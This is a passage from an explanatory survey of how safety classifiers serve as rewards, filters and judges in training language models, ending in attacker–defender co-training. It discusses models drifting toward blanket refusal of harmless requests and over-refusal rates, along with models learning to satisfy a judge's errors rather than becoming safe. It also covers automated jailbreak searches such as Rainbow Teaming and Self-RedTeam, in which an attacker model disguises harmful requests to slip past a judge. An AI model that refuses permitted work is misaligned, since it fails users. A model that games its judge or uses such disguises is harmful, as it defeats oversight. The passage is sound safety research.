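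All-safe groups become more common as training succeeds. If 60% of responses are safe and each is independent of the others, fewer than 2% of groups will be all safe. At 98%, about 85% will be, and the computer time spent on them is wasted. That is why the Qwen Team removed uniform groups before training, although its filter used the original model's responses, so it could not remove prompts whose groups became uniform later.

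A probability reward avoids the zeros but can exaggerate tiny differences between responses. Suppose the judge gives seven safe responses a 1% chance of harm and gives the eighth, a recipe that mentions a kitchen knife, a 2% chance. The rewards differ by only 0.01, but the standard deviation is also a hundred times smaller than when the eighth response was truly unsafe. The advantages are therefore the same, and the algorithm penalises the recipe as strongly as it penalised the unsafe response.

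Small random differences in the judge's scores will tend to cancel out over many prompts, but the model will learn systematic ones. For example, if refusals consistently score 0.99 and helpful answers 0.98, training would push the model strongly and steadily towards refusal, even on prompts where nothing was unsafe.

One remedy is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole training batch, as a method called REINFORCE++ does. If the batch contains a normal mixture of safe and unsafe responses and its standard deviation is 0.33, a reward difference of 0.01 becomes an advantage difference of 0.03, compared with about 3 under GRPO.

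### Harm as a constraint

The hybrid reward fixes the penalty for harm at −10 before training. If the penalty is too small, the model will learn to produce some harmful responses for the sake of helpfulness, and if it is too large, the model will become overly cautious. The developer may have to train the model several times to find a good value.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) adjusts the penalty for harm automatically during training. Crowdworkers first labelled each response as safe or unsafe by checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Annotators agreed slightly more often when the questions were separate, 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

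The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model, R. The harmlessness data train a *cost model*, C, which learns from both the rankings and the safe/unsafe labels:

P(A is more harmful than B) = σ(C(A) − C(B))

P(A is harmful) = σ(C(A))

The first line makes the cost rise with the degree of harm, so the worse of two harmful responses gets the higher number. The second line sets the zero point, so a response with a cost above zero is probably harmful and one with a cost below zero is probably harmless.

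Training then solves a constrained problem, in which d is a safety margin that the developer chooses:

maximise average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0

The standard technique for such problems introduces a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, which acts as the current price of harm. The model learns to maximise average R − λ × (average C + d). Meanwhile, the algorithm keeps checking whether the constraint holds. If there is too much harm, λ rises, and if the model is safer than it needs to be, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images, writes out the update:

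ln(new λ) = ln(old λ) + α × old λ × J

Here J is a running average of how far the model exceeds the limit, and α controls how fast λ changes. If λ is 1 and α is 0.1, λ rises to about 1.22 when J is 2 and falls to about 0.82 when J is −2. Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ above zero.

Dai and colleagues compared this adjustable penalty weight with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, using GPT-4 to judge the results. Weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed harmlessness. Even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable one.

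Safe RLHF applied its full method three times to Alpaca-7B, an early open model with almost no safety training, and collected new attacks and new human labels between rounds. According to crowdworkers, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human comparisons also put the final model 364 Elo points ahead of the original on helpfulness, which means it should win about 89% of comparisons between the two. Alpaca-7B was a weak starting point, so a modern chat model would have less to gain.

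Dai and colleagues replaced the cost model with the raw scores of an ordinary safety classifier and found that harmlessness improved much less, probably because the classifier had learned only whether a response is harmful. The cost model had also learned from rankings which of two harmful responses is worse, and a model that still produces mostly harmful responses needs that information to improve. This was a single test with a 2023 classifier, and newer classifiers with well-spread scores might do better.

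The constraint also has a weakness, because it limits only the average cost. Nine responses with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of +10 average −0.8, which satisfies a limit of zero despite one very harmful response. Dai and colleagues would have preferred to limit each response separately, but found that hard to do with reinforcement learning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later attempts to tighten the limit. HC-RLHF requires the model to meet the limit with high statistical confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

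### Grading severity

A limit on average cost makes more sense if the cost reflects how bad each harm is. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, provide data for this. Their dataset contains 265,000 question-and-answer pairs with safety labels, and grades the unsafe ones at three levels:

- *Minor* harm causes slight discomfort or limited damage that people can deal with themselves. One example is accidentally giving out a friend's contact details.
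- *Moderate* harm can seriously injure or kill individuals, may break the law, and calls for professional or government help. Disclosing someone's health records counts as moderate.
- *Severe* harm affects whole groups and requires a national or international response, as when a government leaks millions of personal records.

Ji and colleagues used these severity grades to train a moderation classifier, while their cost model used only the harmful and harmless labels. The classifier was 93% accurate at telling safe from unsafe and 85% accurate on severity. It correctly graded 85% of moderate cases but only 64% of severe ones and 47% of minor ones. A reward that used its grades to set a larger penalty at each level would often apply the wrong penalty, including in severe cases.

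The cost model seems to have learned something about severity anyway. When people graded responses on a four-point scale, the model's scores followed their grades and crossed zero near the graders' boundary between unsafe and safe.

Ji and colleagues also repeated the Safe RLHF comparison on three generations of Alpaca models. Models trained with separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness beat their starting points on harmlessness in 87% to 94% of comparisons, compared with 86% to 89% for models trained with ordinary RLHF on a single overall preference. Separating the two judgements helped, but it improved harmlessness on the oldest model by less than half a percentage point.

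### Rewards that depend on the prompt

Another way to prevent blanket refusal is to decide in advance which prompts the model should refuse. Lee and colleagues used the probability reward only on harmful prompts, which made up 40% of their training set. On the rest, the reward was 1 minus the probability that the response was a refusal. In a further version, they replaced the 1 with a helpfulness score between 0 and 1. With that version, the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HarmBench fell from 0.287 to at most 0.033.

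Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, go further and train without any judge of harm in the responses. Each prompt comes with a label, harmful or harmless, and the program checks only whether the model refused:

harmful prompt: reward = format points + refusal points

harmless prompt: reward = format points − refusal points + helpfulness bonus

The model earns format points for writing its safety reasoning and its answer in separate, marked sections. It can earn refusal points only if it refuses, and the bonus only if it answers. A reward model scores all the answers to a prompt, and the bonus is the answer's score after normalising as in GRPO and replacing negative values with zero. A mediocre answer to a harmless question therefore gets no bonus and no penalty, and still scores higher than a refusal.

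Training required only about 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless prompts, a small set of tricky cases, and fewer than 200 steps. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, fell from 68% to 5%. In a test of over-refusal, the model accepted 91.3% of the harmless requests, up from 88.9%.

The larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct became more reluctant on the same test, with acceptance falling from 96.3% to 93.1%. Llama3.2-3B-Instruct lost 8.3 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These results cast some doubt on the paper's claim to have broken the trade-off between safety and usefulness.

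The refusal check is the weak point because it looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI". A sympathetic reply that begins "I'm sorry to hear about your father" would count as a refusal and lose points, while the shed answer would earn points because it opens with a refusal. The evaluation might not reveal these errors, because Zhang and colleagues measured attack success by applying the same phrase check first and then Llama Guard 3.

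AlphaAlign and the Qwen Team's hybrid reward also treat refusals of harmful prompts in opposite ways. AlphaAlign rewards them, while the hybrid reward penalises them and rewards safe alternatives instead. A label on the prompt is enough to train a model to refuse, but training it to offer safe alternatives requires a judge that can read the response and tell a safe alternative from a harmful answer, which is harder.

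### A reward model that reads the policy

Each of these rewards has a fixed idea of harm, set by the classifier's training or by the labels. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) set out to build a reward that a developer could change by editing the content policy. Their Configurable Safety Reward Model, built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, takes a policy, a conversation and a response, and returns a score between 0 and 1.

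Jiang and colleagues argue that existing judges can't provide good rewards. Classifiers such as Llama Guard tend to give probabilities close to 0 or 1, which are of little use for telling how serious a violation is. Judges that reason at length can produce scores that are too flat or unjustifiably confident. Jiang and colleagues conclude that such models "cannot serve as inner-loop rewards". That is too strong, since the Qwen Team got large improvements from a classifier's plain labels, but a graded score does carry more information than a label.

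To teach the model about degrees of harm, the researchers generated stricter and more lenient versions of the same rule. For a category such as violence, a language model listed specific kinds of violation, ranked them by severity, and wrote descriptions that banned the worst few and allowed the rest. The researchers then trained the model to give the same response a lower safety score under the stricter of two versions. Language models sometimes wrote a "lenient" rule that was stricter than intended, so the researchers kept a pair only if a classifier's verdicts matched the intended order. When they checked 100 of the remaining pairs by hand, 85% were in the right order.

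Deleting categories, as Llama Guard does, can only turn an unsafe example into a safe one. Jiang and colleagues also added categories written for a particular conversation, which could make a safe example unsafe.

The resulting scores were better calibrated than Llama Guard 3's on custom policies, with an average error of 0.076 compared with 0.169. On the WildGuard data, where the rules were more conventional, the two were calibrated almost equally well.

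The reward for reinforcement learning was the safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, so a response that fails on either count gets a low reward. With invented scores between 0 and 1, a refusal that scores 0.99 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness gets about 0.10. A harmful answer that scores 0.05 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness gets about 0.05, while a good answer with scores of 0.95 and 0.8 gets 0.76.

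They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct this way under five custom policies and compared three sources for the safety score. Under the film production policy, training with REINFORCE++ gave these results:

| Source of the safety score | Safety | Helpfulness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.778 | 4.275 | 3.391 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompted | 0.866 | 3.493 | 3.113 |
| Configurable Safety Reward Model | 0.810 | 4.928 | 3.981 |

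Under all five policies, the new reward model had the best combined score and beat Llama Guard 3 on both safety and helpfulness. One of those comparisons is doubtful, because the paper prints identical Llama Guard 3 figures for the game development and language learning policies.

The prompted Llama model produced the safest results under every policy, but those results were clearly less helpful. A developer who cared mainly about safety might reasonably prefer it. Jiang and colleagues did not test specifically for reward hacking, so it is unclear how reliable their smoother score would be in a longer run, when the trained model would have more time to find the score's errors.

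## Filtering and labelling training data with a classifier

A developer can also use a classifier before training starts, to choose or label training examples. This is simpler than reinforcement learning because the classifier runs over a fixed collection of text and needs no reward formula. But harmful text is usually rare there, so even a good classifier discards far more harmless text than harmful text.

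### What a filter leaves and what it loses

Suppose a developer uses a classifier to filter 100,000 responses, 2% of which are harmful, and discards everything it flags. The classifier misses 11% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Discarded | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,780 | 220 | 2,000 |
| Harmless | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,680 | 93,320 | 100,000 |

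Filtering reduces the share of harmful responses from 2% to 0.24%. But only about 27% of the discarded responses are harmful, so the developer loses nearly three harmless responses for each harmful one removed.

A classifier's false alarms are likely to cluster around subjects such as drugs and self-harm, where the model most needs examples of good answers. Losing 5% of the good data this way could therefore do more harm than losing 5% at random, which may not matter much.

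The error rates in this example are realistic. Ji and colleagues measured two versions of Llama Guard and their own classifier on their dataset. Applied to the same 100,000 responses, their error rates would give these results:

| Classifier | Harm missed | False alarms | Harmful responses kept | Harmless responses lost | Harmful share of discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 41% | 5.5% | 820 | 5,400 | 18% |
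| Llama Guard 2 | 13% | 10.7% | 260 | 10,500 | 14% |
| Ji and colleagues' classifier | 6% | 7.7% | 120 | 7,500 | 20% |

All three had a precision of 87% to 91% in the original test, where nearly half the answers were unsafe. Their own classifier also had the advantage of being trained on data from the same source.

Running the same classifier twice would miss the same 220 harmful responses. If a different classifier had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would miss only 24 of those 220, but it would also remove another 4,655 harmless responses. In practice, the two classifiers' mistakes are likely to overlap, especially if they were trained on the same data.

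### Discarding responses before supervised training

Supervised training teaches a model to imitate the responses in its training set, so the obvious use of a classifier is to remove harmful responses before training. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) describes two ways to do this for conversations collected from people. One removes an example if the classifier flags either the response or the conversation leading up to it. The other removes everything an author wrote if the classifier flags more than 12% of that author's posts.

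The author rule can catch harmful posts that the classifier misses individually, but it is more likely to wrongly remove people who post little. With a 5% false-alarm rate and independent errors, someone with ten harmless posts has about a 9% chance of removal, because two flags are enough. Someone with fifty harmless posts has about a 1% chance, because removal takes seven flags.

Automated judges can also help to create training examples. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) searched for prompts that made a chatbot respond harmfully, then trained the chatbot to refuse them. They kept the prompts in a 100-cell grid, with one prompt for each combination of ten kinds of harm and ten styles of attack, such as role play and misspelling.

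At each step, the program picked a prompt from the grid and a different cell for a new version of it. A language model rewrote the prompt to fit the new cell's harm and style, and the program dropped the result if it was too similar to the original. The target chatbot then answered the new prompt. A judge compared this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell, and the program kept the prompt that drew the more harmful answer.

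There was therefore no fixed threshold for entering the grid. The researchers preferred comparisons partly because a numerical score has a maximum, and once a prompt reaches it, a better one can't score higher.

The judge was a general model, Llama 2 70B, instructed to pick the less safe answer. Llama Guard had a smaller role in the search. Its scores showed which cells had weak prompts, and the program tried to fill those cells more often. The researchers also used Llama Guard and GPT-4 to measure how many of the final prompts worked.

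The researchers built 15 grids of attack prompts against Llama 2-chat 7B, 1,500 prompts in total, and set aside three grids for testing. They used a larger Llama model to generate refusals to the other 1,200 prompts, then fine-tuned the 7B model on those refusals. On the 300 test prompts, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3% as measured by GPT-4, and from 95% to 0.7% as measured by Llama Guard. Scores on two general benchmarks each fell by less than one percentage point.

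But when Samvelyan and colleagues ran the whole search again against the fine-tuned chatbot, 39% of the new prompts succeeded. This is still far below 92%, but it is a much better estimate of the chatbot's remaining weakness than the 0.3% measured on the test prompts, because those came from the same search as the training prompts. The second search could find weaknesses that the training had missed.

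### Keeping the best of several responses

A developer can sample several responses to each prompt and keep the one that a judge scores as safest, instead of discarding bad responses from an existing collection. This is called rejection sampling if the developer then trains on the chosen responses. The same selection can happen when the model answers a user, without further training, and is then usually called best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of responses sampled.

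If each response has a 30% chance of being harmful, the chance that four independent responses are all harmful is under 1%. A perfect judge would therefore find a harmless response for more than 99% of prompts. The developer can also set a minimum score and drop any prompt whose best response falls below it.

With an imperfect judge, a larger N increases the chance of selecting a harmful response that the judge wrongly scores as safe. Suppose one response in 1,000 is harmful but earns the highest safety score. With a single sample, the developer gets such a response 0.1% of the time. Choosing the best of 16 raises this to 1.6%, and the best of 100 raises it to 9.5%. Selecting on safety alone also favours refusals, for the same reason that a safety-only reward does.

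In *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested best-of-N sampling with a judge built from the model's internal activity. As a language model reads text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called a representation. Safe and unsafe responses produce noticeably different representations at the last token. The researchers trained a linear classifier on each layer and combined the results into one safety score, which takes very little compute.

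Best-of-N sampling reduced the average share of unsafe responses from 41.1% to 25.1% for Llama 2 7B and from 26.1% to 14.4% for Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 38.4% to 36.3% for Llama 2 13B. Each figure is the average of six results, because two safety classifiers, Llama Guard 2 and MD-Judge, each judged the responses to three sets of prompts.

### Building preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Liu and colleagues used to train GuardReasoner, works on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It compares the model with a frozen reference copy and needs no separate reward model. For a preferred response A and a rejected response B, training minimises:

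loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(P(A) / P₀(A)) − ln(P(B) / P₀(B))])

P is the probability under the trained model and P₀ the probability under the reference. At the start they are equal, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. The loss falls as A gains probability relative to B.

A developer can use a classifier to build preference pairs. The developer samples responses to each prompt, then takes one the classifier labels safe as the preferred response and one it labels unsafe as the rejected response. If the classifier gives probabilities, the developer can also require a minimum gap between the probabilities for the two responses.

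The choice of prompts strongly affects what the model learns. Suppose the developer samples two responses to each ordinary prompt, 2% of responses are harmful, and the classifier has the same 11% and 5% error rates, with independent errors. The classifier gives the two responses different labels for about 12% of prompts. In 73% of those pairs, both responses are harmless, so the model mostly learns to avoid whatever sets off false alarms. On prompts designed to provoke harm, where half the responses are harmful, about 85% of the pairs with different labels contain one harmless and one harmful response, both labelled correctly.

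Like other preference data, a fixed set of pairs goes out of date as the model changes. Online DPO avoids this by sampling and scoring new responses during training, but this takes a lot of compute. Deng and colleagues, looking for a method that needs less, suggest that DPO mostly changes which responses a model prefers and leaves roughly the same range of responses it could write. If so, rescoring the existing responses should work almost as well as sampling new ones.

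They first sampled responses from the model and used the score from its internal representations to form pairs. During training, they recalculated the scores and used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn them into a confidence that the preferred response was really the safer one:

confidence = σ(α × (score of A − score of B))

The constant α controls how strongly a difference in scores affects the confidence. With α at 1 and a one-point lead for A, the confidence is 73%, so training gives 73% of the weight to preferring A and 27% to preferring B. If the scores later become equal, the weights do too. This is the sensible reading of the method, although the paper's equations, taken literally, swap the two weights. The researchers also kept updating the classifiers used to compute the score, because training changes the representations they take as input.

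The table gives the average percentage of unsafe responses, with the cost in computation relative to supervised fine-tuning.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Qwen2.5 7B | Cost for a 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.0 | 25.0 | 22.4 | 1 |
| DPO with fixed pairs | 25.7 | 25.7 | 10.8 | 2.0 |
| DPO with re-ranking | 21.4 | 24.6 | 7.2 | 2.1 |
| Online DPO | 17.1 | 22.6 | 4.8 | 688 |

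On the two 7B models, re-ranking achieved about half or more of the gain from online DPO with a tiny fraction of the compute. On the 13B model, it barely beat supervised fine-tuning. The Qwen result is also uncertain, because the paper reports an average of 5.9% but the six individual results average 7.2%. Two of the six are identical to those for ordinary DPO, which may be a copying error.

Re-ranking can only reorder responses that the developer has already collected, so if training leads the model to a new kind of harmful answer, no pair will contain it.

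### Removing documents before pretraining

Filtering can start earlier, with the web pages and papers used for pretraining. The best-documented example is a filter for dangerous biological knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. The models trained first on about 410 million web documents, then on a smaller, higher-quality collection.

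The filter had two stages. First, a program searched each document for 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from papers on relevant subjects. About 92% of the web documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed immediately. A small classifier then scored the rest in chunks, and the filter removed any document with a chunk that scored above the threshold.

The researchers set that threshold at 0.0105, so an estimated chance of about 1% that a document belonged to the target category was enough for the classifier to flag it. This removed 5% of the higher-quality collection, compared with 2% at a conventional threshold of 0.5. They chose to lose more harmless documents so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones. They also tried a stricter filter that skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, which was 8.4% of the web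 documents.

The models were tested on biology questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. All figures are percentages of correct answers, and guessing would score 25% on both versions of the test.

| Filter | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Term list only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Term list, then classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

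With the options hidden, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general ability was about the same as before. The full two-stage filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The filtered models also resisted relearning what the filter had removed, even after further training on about 300 million tokens of that kind of text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. But they could still use a relevant passage in the prompt, so the filter offers little protection when a model can search for the information.

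Filtering for harmful content in general has worked less well. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). They used both a prompted language model and a smaller trained classifier and took the higher score, which catches more harm but also flags more safe text. They then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the data.

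All the models also received ordinary safety training, and at that point nearly all attacks failed. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, which is known to weaken safety training, and attacked them again:

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score-0 text plus rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
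| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% |

The rewritten text explained sensitive subjects in a careful, educational way. The moral education texts were articles about why particular requests are harmful. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model needs some exposure to unsafe material to learn how to respond to it. The five-point rise from filtering alone is modest and comes from one small model, so it is weak evidence that filtering does damage, but there is no sign that filtering helped.

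O'Brien and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the different results. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so removing them leaves a gap in what the model knows. Rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime requires no special knowledge, and a model can learn it from almost anywhere in its training data. This is still a hypothesis, and the two projects also used different models and tests.

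General harm is also harder to define in a web page than in a conversation. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) presents a classifier that separates "toxic" pages from "topical" ones, which discuss a harmful subject without being harmful. The classifier reached an F1 score of 85%, and most of its false alarms were pages reporting on harm. In early tests by Maini and colleagues, a small Llama model gave an article about motorised sunglasses a score of 4 for "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure".

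Llama Guard 3 did very poorly at matching GPT-4o-mini's scores for web text. The comparison is a little unfair because the scoring guide counts mild swearing and casual references to alcohol as slightly unsafe, and Llama Guard has a different policy. Still, a developer can't assume that a classifier trained on conversations will work on web pages.

An audit of the classifier that Maini and colleagues released shows how the low share of harm makes this worse. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran the classifier over a large web collection, and it gave 4.7% of documents a score of 3 or more. They had Claude Opus 4.6 check 975 documents with the top score of 5, and it agreed that 2.7% were severe but rated 61% as benign. Typical false alarms included safety data sheets, source code and website ownership records.

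Minder and colleagues could accept so many false alarms because they kept the flagged documents. They inserted short comments that responded to each document according to a written set of values, so a false alarm only added comments to a harmless document. The resulting models resisted attacks better than a model that learned nothing from the flagged documents.

Some developers still use much simpler filters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content and personal information from the pretraining data of the language model Beam, and lists detecting individual harms as future work.

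### Why a filter's errors stay fixed

In the example with 100,000 responses, the classifier misses 220 harmful ones. That number stays the same however long training lasts, because the model being trained does not affect what is in the dataset. The model still learns from those 220 responses.

In online reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model generates the training data. If the classifier misses one kind of harmful answer and that kind earns a high reward, training makes it more common. The classifier then misses more harmful answers, even though its weaknesses haven't changed.

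A fixed dataset is also easier to check. People could review all 6,680 discarded responses for about $530, at the TikTok study's rate of 8 cents per item, and restore most of the 4,900 harmless ones. Finding the missed harm is harder because only about one in 424 kept responses is harmful. The audit by Minder and colleagues covered only flagged documents, so it does not measure how much harm the classifier missed.

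The difference shrinks when a developer repeats the process by training on filtered responses, sampling new ones from the trained model, filtering them with the same classifier and training again. Harmful responses that the classifier flags become rarer with each round, while those it misses keep passing through. Having people check a random sample of the kept responses after each round would show whether the harmful responses it misses are becoming more common.

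## Training an attacker and a defender under one judge

Training a chatbot on a fixed set of attacks leaves it vulnerable to others. After Samvelyan and colleagues taught a chatbot to refuse the attacks from their grids, a fresh search found new prompts that succeeded 39% of the time. Co-training tries to address this by training an attacker model alongside the chatbot. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to get past the chatbot's safety training, the chatbot (here called the defender) answers the rewritten version, and a judge scores the result. Both models learn from the score, so the attacks change as the defender improves.

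In *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024) built an early version of this setup with two 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and Llama Guard as the judge. The defender's reward was the probability that Llama Guard assigned to "safe", and the attacker's reward rose as that probability fell. Training alternated between the two, with 200 steps for the defender and then 400 for the attacker.

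The attacker tended to settle on one kind of prompt that worked. In two of the paper's examples, it turned a question about a drug and a request about explosives into almost the same question about disposing of a body. The researchers therefore added a reward for prompts that differed from earlier ones in wording and meaning.

On prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data, the defender gave unsafe answers 9.3% of the time without this diversity reward and 4.5% with it. Ordinary reinforcement learning for the same number of steps gave 10.9%, so training against an attacker helped only a little until the attacks became more varied. Llama Guard both judged these answers and supplied the training reward, so we can't tell from these figures whether the defender became safer or only learned to satisfy Llama Guard.

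### Self-RedTeam's rewards

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2026) introduces Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. Each round starts with a harmful or benign seed prompt. The attacker rewrites a harmful seed to make the harm harder to spot, and a benign seed to make it look suspicious while keeping it benign. In both roles, the model reasons before it writes, and neither its opponent nor the judge sees that reasoning.

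WildGuard then provides its three labels, for prompt harm, response harm and refusal. Two terms make up the contest:

harm term = +a if the response is harmless, −a if it is harmful

refusal term = +b if the defender refuses a harmful prompt or answers a benign one, otherwise −b

defender's game reward = harm term + refusal term

attacker's game reward = −(harm term + refusal term)

If a and b are both 1, the defender's rewards are:

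| WildGuard's label for the prompt | WildGuard's labels for the response | Harm term | Refusal term | Defender's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmless refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Benign | Harmless answer | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Benign | Harmless refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Benign | Harmful answer | −1 | +1 | 0 |

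Some prompts are benign, so a defender that refuses everything can't earn the maximum reward, and the attacker can earn points by getting the defender to refuse a benign prompt. Responding to a harmful request with a safe alternative earns the defender two points less than refusing, so this reward, like AlphaAlign's, teaches the model to refuse.

Two more reward terms are not part of the competition between attacker and defender. Both roles earn points for putting their reasoning and answer in the right format. The attacker also gains points if WildGuard gives the rewritten prompt the same label as the seed, harmful or benign, and loses points otherwise. This term discourages the attacker from turning benign seeds into harmful prompts, which would leave the defender with too few benign ones.

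The researchers used 26,000 seed prompts, half of them harmful. The attacker rewrote half of the harmful prompts and half of the others, and the defender answered the remaining prompts in their original form. The researchers trained with REINFORCE++ and normalised the advantages separately for each role. They found this separation critical when one model learns from opposite rewards.

The training also included supervised learning on the original model's own answers to 30,000 ordinary prompts. Without this, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell from 36.9% to 21.0%.

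### What an equilibrium guarantees

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Liu and colleagues prove that if their game reaches one, the judge will score every answer as safe, whatever the prompt. The proof uses a simplified game in which an unsafe answer earns the defender −1, a refusal earns 0, and no safe answer earns less than 0. The attacker gets the negative of the defender's reward.

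Suppose that at equilibrium some prompt still gets an unsafe answer. The attacker could send that prompt every time and keep the defender's score at −1. The attacker's equilibrium strategy must do at least as well as this, so the defender's average must already be −1. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing everything, so the game was not at equilibrium.

"Safe" in this theorem means only that the judge's score is at least zero. If the judge wrongly passes a harmful answer, that answer counts as safe and the equilibrium can include it.

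Playing the game won't reliably expose the judge's misses either. Suppose the attacker disguises a harmful request so well that WildGuard labels it benign, and WildGuard also misses the harm in the defender's answer. If each reward term is worth one point, the defender gets +2 for that answer and would have got 0 for refusing. The attacker gets −2 and loses further points because the prompt's label no longer matches the seed's. So the attacker learns to avoid one of the most dangerous prompts it could find, and the defender learns to keep answering it. The attacker has a reason to look for false alarms, though, because it gains points whenever WildGuard flags a harmless answer.

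The theorem also doesn't quite fit the rewards that Liu and colleagues use. When a and b are equal, a harmful answer to a benign prompt scores 0, the same as a refusal, so the proof carries over only if the harm term is larger than the refusal term. In an appendix, the paper treats the extra terms as constraints and forbids the defender from refusing benign prompts, which rules out the refuse-everything strategy that the proof depends on. The proof still works if some permitted strategy refuses harmful prompts and answers benign ones safely, but the paper doesn't make that argument.

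The theorem also does not show that training reaches an equilibrium. For their own game, Zheng and colleagues prove that the distance from equilibrium after T rounds is at most proportional to 1/√T, so four times as many rounds halve the bound. But their proof assumes that every update is perfect, and it applies to the average of the models from all rounds, while their practical algorithm keeps only the last pair.

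*DACE* (2026) describes two ways in which real training departs from equilibrium. The attacker collapses onto a few successful strategies, and the defender loses its resistance to earlier attacks. The paper addresses the first problem by rewarding varied strategies and the second by keeping a pool of old attacks to reuse against the defender.

### Results on five models

Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with training only the defender, on fixed prompts. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, on disguised harmful requests. Both trained versions include the supervised training.

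| Model | WildJailbreak: original | Defender only | Both roles | HarmBench: original | Defender only | Both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6 | 65.5 | 53.9 | 26.5 | 19.3 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 | 56.6 | 48.9 | 27.8 | 15.9 | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 | 13.1 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 25.9 | 21.4 | 25.9 | 13.7 | 14.4 |

Self-RedTeam made every model safer, but defender-only training achieved much of the same improvement. Training both roles helped most on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the seeds. On HarmBench, two of the four models did slightly worse when both roles were trained than with defender-only training.

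The fifth model was a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its safety training removed. The success rate of WildJailbreak attacks against it fell from 99.1% to 24.0%, which suggests that the method can teach safe behaviour to a model that has almost none. But the share of disguised benign prompts that it answered also fell, from 99.2% to 80.6%. The other four models still answered between 93.6% and 97.9% of these prompts.

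The abstract's claim of improvements of "up to 95%" matches the ordinary Llama model's result on undisguised requests from WildGuard's test set, where attack success fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. On disguised requests, the same model improved by 44% to 68%.

Training only the attacker had clearer drawbacks. The attacker used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks against a fixed defender, whereas no tactic exceeded 30% when both roles were trained. Late in training, the attacker trained alone also kept harmful seeds harmful and benign seeds benign only about 60% of the time.

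The researchers then repeated the Qwen2.5-7B experiment with a newer judge, Qwen3Guard, in place of WildGuard. The switch lowered attack success from 48.9% to 44.1% on WildJailbreak and from 16.1% to 14.2% on HarmBench. Qwen3Guard gave better results on eight of eleven safety measures and the same result on one. The other two, which measure willingness to answer benign prompts, worsened by about a percentage point or less.

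### Are the gains specific to the judge?

WildGuard supplied the rewards and also scored many test responses, so the improvement could partly reflect WildGuard's errors. Liu and colleagues give three arguments against this.

They first cite a model trained with Qwen3Guard, which did well when WildGuard scored it. It should have done badly if models only learned to exploit their training judge. They also tested adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model they target, and scored them with judges that had no part in training. Attack success still fell, for example from 30.5% to 18.5% for Qwen2.5-7B under PAIR, as scored by HarmBench's own classifier.

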